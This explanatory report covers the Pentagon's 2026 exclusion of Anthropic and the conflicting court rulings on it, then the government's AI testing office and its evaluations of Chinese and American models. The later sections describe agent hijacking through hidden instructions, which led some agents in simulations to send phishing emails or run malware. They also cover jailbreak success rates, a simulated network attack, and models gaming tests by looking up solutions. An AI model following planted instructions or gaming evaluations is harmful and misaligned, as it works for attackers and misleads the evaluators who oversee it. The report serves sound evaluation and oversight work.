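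More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full restrictions would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made these estimates as a plaintiff and assumed the restrictions would stand, but courts limited them within weeks.

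By mid-April, one court had blocked the ban and another had let part of it stand. According to MeriTalk, this roughly meant that Anthropic could not take part in Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and that defense contractors could use Claude, though not in their work for the Pentagon.

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon longer than planned. An internal memo of 5 March had set a deadline of 1 September, 180 days later. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven, the Palantir-built system that the military uses for intelligence and targeting, had switched months earlier.

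Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He is not a neutral judge, but having several suppliers is better than having one. Another official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. That official mostly blamed the systems, where users couldn't build agents or connect AI to their inboxes, so the remark isn't good evidence that Claude itself is better.

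### Mythos and the end of 2026

The government's need for Anthropic's newest technology complicated the ban almost immediately. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities, available for defensive security work. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. On 17 April, Amodei met senior White House officials for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". According to news reports from around that time, OMB was preparing to let agencies use Mythos, and the NSA and NASA were already deploying it.

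The Pentagon was telling contractors to remove Claude while the NSA, one of its own agencies, was reportedly using Anthropic's most powerful model. A defender of the ban could say that a supplier can be acceptable for searching for software flaws but not for planning military operations, because the two uses are very different. The government submitted no evidence to Lin explaining the difference.

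Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government improved in the autumn. It joined the White House safety accord in September and signed a new discount agreement with GSA in October. The Pentagon did not change its position. Lin ruled against the designation on 27 August, but the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law. In early September Michael wrote on X that the company remained a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's action under the second law, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

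On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

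## What have the courts said about excluding an AI company?

Two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the administration had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. Four weeks later, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) upheld another exclusion, which Hegseth had ordered the same day as the one Lin struck down but under a different statute. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but the government can't use Trump's ban to cut Anthropic off everywhere else.

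### The two statutes

Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41 both let officials exclude a technology supplier without the usual proceedings for barring a contractor. Congress passed what is now section 3252 in 2010 because, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, it worried that the global computer trade had left military networks open to attack. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed a year after it banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky's products from federal networks.

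| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Heads of the Pentagon and the military departments | Head of any executive agency |
| Whose conduct matters | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other acts that "subvert" a system, so as to spy on it or to deny, disrupt or degrade its use | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other acts that "manipulate" a product, so as to spy on it or to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use |
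| Products covered | Information technology for national security systems | Information technology generally, including software and services |
| Warning to the company | None required | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency can delay if the need is urgent |
| Findings required | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
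| Explanation to Congress | Required | Required |
| Where the company can sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

Both statutes let the Pentagon stop its contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on covered work, but they don't let it control whom those contractors deal with privately. Lin noted that section 3252 gives the Secretary no power over other agencies' purchases, and that the regulations exempt equipment a contractor acquires only incidentally. Lawfare pointed out that the 2018 act has a separate procedure for wider orders, which can shut a company out of potentially all federal contracts. Hegseth's determination was not that broad.

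### Why one dispute became two cases

Hegseth relied on both statutes on 3 March. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that Anthropic had to challenge the section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit. Section 3252 does not require this, so Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in an ordinary district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside agency actions that are unlawful or badly reasoned. In the same lawsuit, it also challenged Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's social media post. It filed both cases on 9 March.

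The split also affected what evidence each court could consider. Lin could use sworn statements from Anthropic about how its technology works, at least on the constitutional claims, but an appeals court reviewing an agency's decision normally relies on the agency's own record.

### The rulings from March to September

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. She found that Anthropic was likely to win on its free speech, due process and statutory claims, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues*. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, but did not ask it for an emergency stay.

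On 8 April, Anthropic had less success in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion during the case. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The court's *Order* (2026) called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The judges gave more weight to the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict". They did not decide whether the exclusion was legal, but agreed to hear the case quickly.

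At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, sounded sympathetic to the government. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson openly criticized Hegseth's decision.

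The court then asked for more briefs. By 4 June, the Pentagon had answered Anthropic's request for reconsideration. Anthropic later filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first. These steps partly explain why the expedited case took four more months.

On 27 August, Judge Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because no important fact was in dispute. Anthropic won on free speech, due process and two claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had no constitutional power to issue his order, because Anthropic's passing references to procurement statutes didn't prove he lacked that power.

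Several agencies also won on particular claims. For example, Lin found that NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs had taken only interim steps, so Anthropic could not challenge those steps as final orders. She refused the government's request to pause her ruling for a week.

**25 September.** Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the section 4713 exclusion in case No. 26-1049. Henderson dissented.

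### How the judges' reasoning differs

| Question | Lin | Katsas and Rao | Henderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a supply-chain risk? | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Control over a product that could deny or disrupt its use, whatever the motive | Intentional subversion by deceptive means |
| Does a supplier's open refusal count? | No | It can | No |
| Was this retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the Pentagon acted over a contract term | Not addressed |
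| Did Anthropic get due process? | No, it needed notice beforehand | Yes | Not addressed |
| How much deference is due? | Some, but the government must have a basis for its fear | More than usual on national security | Not addressed |

Henderson's dissent dealt only with the meaning of supply-chain risk, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by the tech trade association CCIA. She therefore didn't endorse Lin's constitutional rulings, although she would have ruled for Anthropic.

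**The meaning of "risk".** Anthropic argued that Congress wrote section 4713 to stop hostile states and other bad actors. The majority replied that the statute's verbs do not require a bad motive, so it considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow".

Henderson thought the statute was about "nefarious actors", but the text could reasonably support either side. Judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, which supports Henderson's reading because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". But the list also contains "extract data", which a company can do without malice, and "maliciously" applies to only one of the four acts. Congress also wrote "any person" in 2018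 where it had written "adversary" in 2010.

The majority's definition of "manipulate" still seems too broad to exclude much. Every developer skillfully arranges and controls its model by training it. The outcome then depends almost entirely on whether the developer's choices could "deny" or "disrupt" the customer's use, and the limits on any product could do that.

Lin's question was easier because section 3252 requires an "adversary". She concluded that Congress was concerned with covert acts and hacks, not a supplier's public position on contract terms. She wrote that a company doesn't become a potential adversary because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

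The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a risk, and based this on more than a disagreement over wording. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority also pointed to a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation.

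Lin gave the same kind of evidence much less weight. In 2025, Claude refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggested that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

The factual disagreement matters because the original fear of a remote shutdown has little support, but a refusal that Anthropic trains into a model stays there. If Claude refused to help with a lawful mission, Anthropic's lack of remote access and its good intentions would make no difference to the soldiers.

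The Pentagon tests each new model itself, which partly addresses this concern because the tests should reveal most ordinary refusals. The Pentagon could then reject the model without calling its maker a security risk. An open refusal is therefore less dangerous than sabotage, because a saboteur would design the behavior to pass the tests.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish criticism, even when the critic is a contractor. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still win by proving it would have done the same without the speech.

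Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused the company of "sanctimonious rhetoric". The administration announced the punishment the day after Amodei's public refusal. The Pentagon had also accepted the two limits for two years without recording a supply-chain concern.

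The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. The best evidence for this is Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February, in which he threatened the designation if Anthropic rejected the term. He carried out the threat after Anthropic refused, which looks more like a contract dispute than an attempt to silence a critic.

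But the government weakened this argument before Lin by saying it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have saved the company. The majority's contrast with AI regulation also leaves out the speech Lin cared about most, Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's position.

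The government usually has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin refused to apply the more lenient test used in those cases because a customer doesn't normally order third parties to stop dealing with a supplier. She added that Anthropic would win under that test anyway. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

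**Due process** normally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking away something it has a legal right to. Lin found that Anthropic had lost its good name and its right to compete for federal work. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision, issued nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have warned Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a Chinese military company.

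Michael assumed in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. If the government had warned the company first, Anthropic might have corrected that assumption with a single letter. Lin saw no need for secrecy, since the government later put its whole record on the public docket, or for speed, since the Pentagon controls when it deploys any future Claude model.

The D.C. Circuit majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Section 4713 lets an agency act first when national security is urgent and hear the company afterwards. That is reasonable for a supplier that might destroy evidence or plant malicious code. The urgency is less clear here, because Hegseth had given Anthropic three days to decide and the Pentagon up to six months to find a replacement.

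The majority said it owed "more deference" to the Pentagon on "assessments of national security", and that the president and the Secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks. Judges know less than the Pentagon about how a model might fail in combat, so deference could help Hegseth show that Claude was risky. But it would not settle the meaning of "manipulate", because courts have decided for themselves what a statute means since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024.

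Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found nothing to defer to in this case. In his first court statement, on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger from future updates. The government also never explained which milder measures it had considered. In six identical letters to congressional committees, Hegseth said only that none was reasonably available.

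The wrong official had also written the risk assessment. The Pentagon's own regulations assign it to the department's intelligence chief, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it himself. He said his office had taken over the task in a reorganization, but the regulation still named the intelligence chief. A separate assessor would have been a useful check on a negotiator who was angry with the other side.

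### Can both rulings be right?

The two courts' readings of the statutes can both be correct. A supplier could fall outside section 3252 because it isn't an adversary and still be "any person" under section 4713. Judge Lin did not decide what section 4713 means, and the D.C. Circuit did not review the section 3252 designation.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The courts may have disagreed because they reviewed punishments of very different sizes. A ban on Claude in military systems has an obvious connection to the Pentagon's complaint, but a ban at the Treasury doesn't. The government didn't defend Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute allowed it. A judge could consistently uphold the narrow military exclusion and strike down the rest as retaliation.

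That doesn't remove the conflict, because Lin also found the narrower section 3252 designation retaliatory. The two designations have the same date and mostly the same reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's reasons in the D.C. Circuit case also came largely from an under secretary's memo. The Pentagon's case is strongest for excluding Anthropic from military systems and becomes much weaker as the ban extends to customers with no role in national security.

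### What the government and contractors can do now

The Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude, remove it from its systems and make contractors do the same in their work for the department. It can also buy from another company for ordinary commercial reasons, and no court has questioned its right to do so. It can't rely on the section 3252 designation or enforce Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

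The exclusion covers all Anthropic affiliates, products and services, according to Mayer Brown (2026). As worded, it includes Mythos, so the department would seem to need an exception for the NSA's reported use of that model.

*Defense contractors* can't supply Claude to the Pentagon, directly or inside another product. They can use it for their private customers, their own payroll and their work for civilian agencies. It's less clear whether they can use Claude to write code for a military system, since finished code doesn't necessarily contain Claude. The majority described the risk as the "integration of Claude into the Department's information systems", which arguably doesn't cover such code. But the Pentagon told its staff in March to put the prohibition into all current and future contracts, so a contractor should check the clause in its own contract before relying on that argument.

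Civilian agencies can buy and use Claude, as they began to do again through GSA's new agreement in October, but they don't have to. Under Lin's ruling, they can still end a contract for a lawful reason, such as another model being cheaper, but not to carry out Trump's order.

The head of a civilian agency could also try to exclude Anthropic under section 4713. The September ruling would help the agency on the definition of risk, but the agency would still need its own findings and would have to explain why it was not just obeying the order that Lin had found unconstitutional. Anthropic would have to challenge that exclusion in the D.C. Circuit.

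### Did the September ruling widen the statute?

Technology companies worry that the government can now treat ordinary contract terms as a security threat. CCIA argues that the majority turned a protection against malicious foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". CCIA isn't neutral, since it and several other trade groups had joined a brief supporting Anthropic. But Henderson made much the same point, writing that on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

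A company might sell the Army mapping software for 500 users and program it to reject the 501st. Under the majority's test, that limit "declines to grant" access, and the company's innocent reason doesn't matter. Excluding the company would be hard to justify as necessary, since the Army could presumably buy another license. But the company would have to rely on the Pentagon to show restraint and on a judge's willingness to check it, because the definition of risk wouldn't protect the company.

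One argument that the ruling didn't widen the statute is that Congress chose broader words in 2018 than in 2010, so a court that gives those words their ordinary meaning is applying the statute as written. The other requirements also remain, so an agency must still find an exclusion necessary, rule out less intrusive measures, tell Congress and defend itself in court.

AFPI, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, defends the result on different grounds. Responding to Lin's ruling, its senior fellow Joel Thayer agreed that courts must be able to review national security decisions. He said a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

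Under Thayer's distinction, a new supplier could refuse a term, but Anthropic was already embedded when the Pentagon demanded a new one. An embedded supplier would have to accept any later demand or risk exclusion, even if the Pentagon had agreed to the original limits. The textual argument is better, but how much the remaining safeguards protect suppliers depends on how courts enforce them. Lin found that Hegseth, acting under section 3252, had merely asserted that milder measures were unavailable. If courts accept such an assertion under section 4713, the necessity requirement will stop very few exclusions.

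### Rehearing and the Ninth Circuit

In its rehearing petition of 13 October, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says that Secretary Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings.

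The petition was still pending in mid-November, and full-court rehearings are rare. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) nevertheless thinks one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling give the other judges a reason to rehear this case.

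If the full court agreed to rehear the case, it would normally cancel the panel's judgment. Claude would still be excluded from Pentagon systems in the meantime, because no court has suspended the section 4713 exclusion. To lift the exclusion, Anthropic would have to ask again for a stay or win the case. If the court refuses a rehearing, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

In California, both sides had agreed to put the government's Ninth Circuit appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. That appeal concerns only the March injunction, which Lin's final ruling in August largely superseded, so the government would need to appeal that ruling too. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to do so. No Ninth Circuit decision had become public by early December. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin that the designation was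 retaliation and the D.C. Circuit doesn't change its ruling, two appeals courts will have reached different conclusions about the same events, which would make the Supreme Court more likely to step in.

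## How does the government test AI models, and what has it found?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examines American models under voluntary agreements with five developers. It also examines Chinese models, which it can usually download. Most of its published evaluations are of Chinese models, which it has found to be several months behind the best American ones. It has published very little about the results of its pre-release tests of American models.

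### From safety institute to standards center

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but kept its testing of cyber, biological and chemical risks. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he had told an awards ceremony in May that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it". The institute had no power to regulate under Biden either.

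The larger change was that competition with China became central to CAISI's job. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include comparing American models with those of "adversary" countries, tracking the use of foreign models, and looking for backdoors (hidden behaviors that someone can trigger later). CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) put support for AI adoption first among CAISI's five focus areas. An office that promotes American AI and also scores it against Chinese AI has an obvious interest in the result, so it matters whether outsiders can check its methods.

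NIST renamed the center again after Trump's "super intelligence" order. The official abbreviation is now CAISSI, although most of the published evaluations use the older name. The center is easy to rename because no statute establishes it. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 22 June, would change that by requiring the Commerce Department to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST.

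CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director. It replaced Burns with Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Anthropic was suing the administration at the time, but it isn't clear whether Burns' history there mattered. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then worked at the research nonprofit MITRE, according to MeriTalk. He resigned after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI in July, about three weeks after being sworn in at NIST.

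CAISI's size is unclear. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) reports that CAISI received $55 million for fiscal 2026, its largest allocation so far, but that figure may cover all of NIST's AI work. NIST's page about the center doesn't include a staff number.

### What the five developers agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, under Biden. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the new agreements in general terms.

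CAISI can test models before and after release. Testing before release gives the developer a chance to fix problems. Testing afterwards covers the product as people use it, including any tools and filters the developer added late.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators test abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. If a model refuses nine out of ten hacking tasks, evaluators can't tell how much it could help a criminal who got around its safeguards. CAISI needs to measure both capabilities and safeguards because a very capable model with weak safeguards is a much bigger problem than a weak model that answers everything.

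The agreements also support testing in classified environments. An expert on nuclear weapons, for instance, can't type secret facts into a company's ordinary servers to see whether the model already knows them. CAISI has experts in measuring AI, but the people who know most about pathogens or nuclear weapons generally work elsewhere in the government. Evaluators from other agencies can take part in the testing, and they give feedback through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a task force of government specialists formed in November 2024 and convened by CAISI.

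NIST's announcement mentions no duty to submit every model, to wait for CAISI's results before release, or to fix what CAISI finds, and it describes any product improvements as voluntary. Companies still have reasons to cooperate. CAISI offers free testing by people with access to government expertise, and refusing might hurt a developer's standing with the government, which is also a customer. In 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum with GSA to support evaluations for the USAi platform, so its tests may come to influence what agencies buy.

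### An evaluation, step by step

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains its methods in enough detail to follow one whole evaluation. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026.

CAISI starts by choosing which risks to measure. For GLM-5.2, it tested the model's hacking ability, its resistance to attackers, and its willingness to help with harmful cyber and biological requests. It also tested general skills such as programming and mathematics. The report contains no test on chemical weapons, although CAISI's instructions include them among the risks.

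CAISI then downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, so it did not have to send its test questions to a Chinese company. It used the settings Z.ai recommends and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. It accessed the American models through their developers' cloud services. For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of those models without the developers' outer safeguards, such as filters that screen requests, but the refusals that developers had trained into the models stayed in place.

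The tasks come from both public and private benchmarks. In ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, and scoring depends on which of 16 milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

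CAISI gives every model a limited budget and the same basic software for using tools. On ExploitBench, each model could send up to 300 messages per task. Without a common limit, a developer could raise its model's score by letting it try for longer.

The comparison models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
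|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

To combine such different tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

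pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, with a model having an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. It then converts abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In CAISI's earlier evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

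This method lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests, but it assumes that a single number describes a model's ability. GLM-5.2 nearly matches the best American models on science questions but is far behind at building cyberattacks, so one score hides the difference that matters most for security. CAISI partly solves this by calculating a separate score for cyber ability.

Finally, CAISI reports the results. It can publish a report on a Chinese model, but for an American model it shares information with the developer, which decides what to change.

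### DeepSeek and Kimi K2

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

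The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent work for the attacker. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In simulations, some sent phishing emails or ran malware. The same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get around refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. These percentages count responses, and CAISI pointed out in its GLM-5.2 report that a jailbroken answer may contain nothing useful, but the gap is still too large to dismiss.

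Lutnick summed up the evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The capability results were less lopsided than he suggested, and some are now out of date. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, but by May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

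CAISI also tests for propaganda. It reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. An American company that tests the model only in English could miss most of the problem. The test's main weakness is that it covers only Chinese talking points, so it can't show that a model is neutral in general and can't replace the bias tests that OMB wants.

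Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed older American models on cyber and software tasks. It solved 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results, which came from a different set of tests, implied a gap of about two months. In CAISI's evaluation, the model came close to the American models on mathematics and science questions, but scored 44% on PortBench against GPT-5.5's 78%, and 46% against 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

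There are good reasons to prefer CAISI's figure. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek picked which scores to advertise. Two of CAISI's tests were not public, which makes it much less likely that the answers were in DeepSeek V4's training data.

The eight-month estimate is less certain than it sounds. CAISI weighted five subjects equally but tested DeepSeek V4 on only one benchmark each for cyber and abstract reasoning, so those two benchmarks would account for about two fifths of the result. DeepSeek did badly on both, and CAISI estimated its cyber score from a subset of the tasks. Someone who cared mostly about mathematics could use the same data to argue that DeepSeek had nearly caught up.

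GLM-5.2 had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The gap may have narrowed since DeepSeek V4, but the two estimates are not directly comparable because CAISI's new evaluation dropped abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4's weakest subjects. In cyber ability, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI keeps PortBench private, which makes the test hard to cheat on but also makes the result hard to verify, because outsiders can't rerun it.

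Small choices in setting up a test can also shift a score, so differences of a few points between models mean little. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10% worse on mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified also tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it suggests its prompts, agent software and token budgets as likely reasons. None of this suggests bias against Chinese models, because CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for GLM-5.2.

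### Safeguards

GLM-5.2's results on safeguards were mixed. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether those biology answers were correct, so the results don't show whether they would be useful.

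No public hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

The comparison with American models is somewhat unequal. CAISI tested the safeguards of American models with their developers' outer filters switched on, as ordinary customers get them, but it ran the Chinese models without added filters, as a company would if it downloaded them and did nothing else. It did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own online services, where results might differ. The comparison is therefore useful to a business choosing between products, but it does not show whether Chinese developers train their models to be less careful.

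The difference hardly matters for the most serious misuse, because anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. CAISI therefore treats its results for open-weight models as a minimum estimate of how easy they are to misuse. The best safeguard for such a model may be that it isn't capable enough to do much damage, so its capability scores matter a great deal.

### Kimi K3 and a simulated break-in

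CAISI worked on the next evaluation with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 online and up to four days before the company planned to publish the weights. The timing was useful because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

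Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2 had put that model at 21%, another sign that setup affects scores. Kimi K3 never reached the highest milestone, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest American models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The two institutes also gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to attack. The exercise, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

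| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Strongest American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

The one complete attack may be the most important result in the report because, although Kimi K3 was well behind on average, a criminal can run it many times and needs only one success. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody gives it initial access. They cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders, did not penalize actions that would have triggered an alarm, and contained a deliberate route to the goal. A well-run company would be a harder target, but plenty of small organizations don't have anyone watching their networks either.

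Kimi K3's overall cyber score is less certain than other models' scores because it comes from ExploitBench alone. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. By December, NIST had also listed an item about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.

### What these tests can miss

Models sometimes find ways to score well on a test without having the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a model with internet access might look up the published solution to a hacking puzzle. Evaluators who look only at the final score would then overestimate its hacking ability, so someone has to read what the model did. CAISI published lessons from its own experience with this problem in December 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*.

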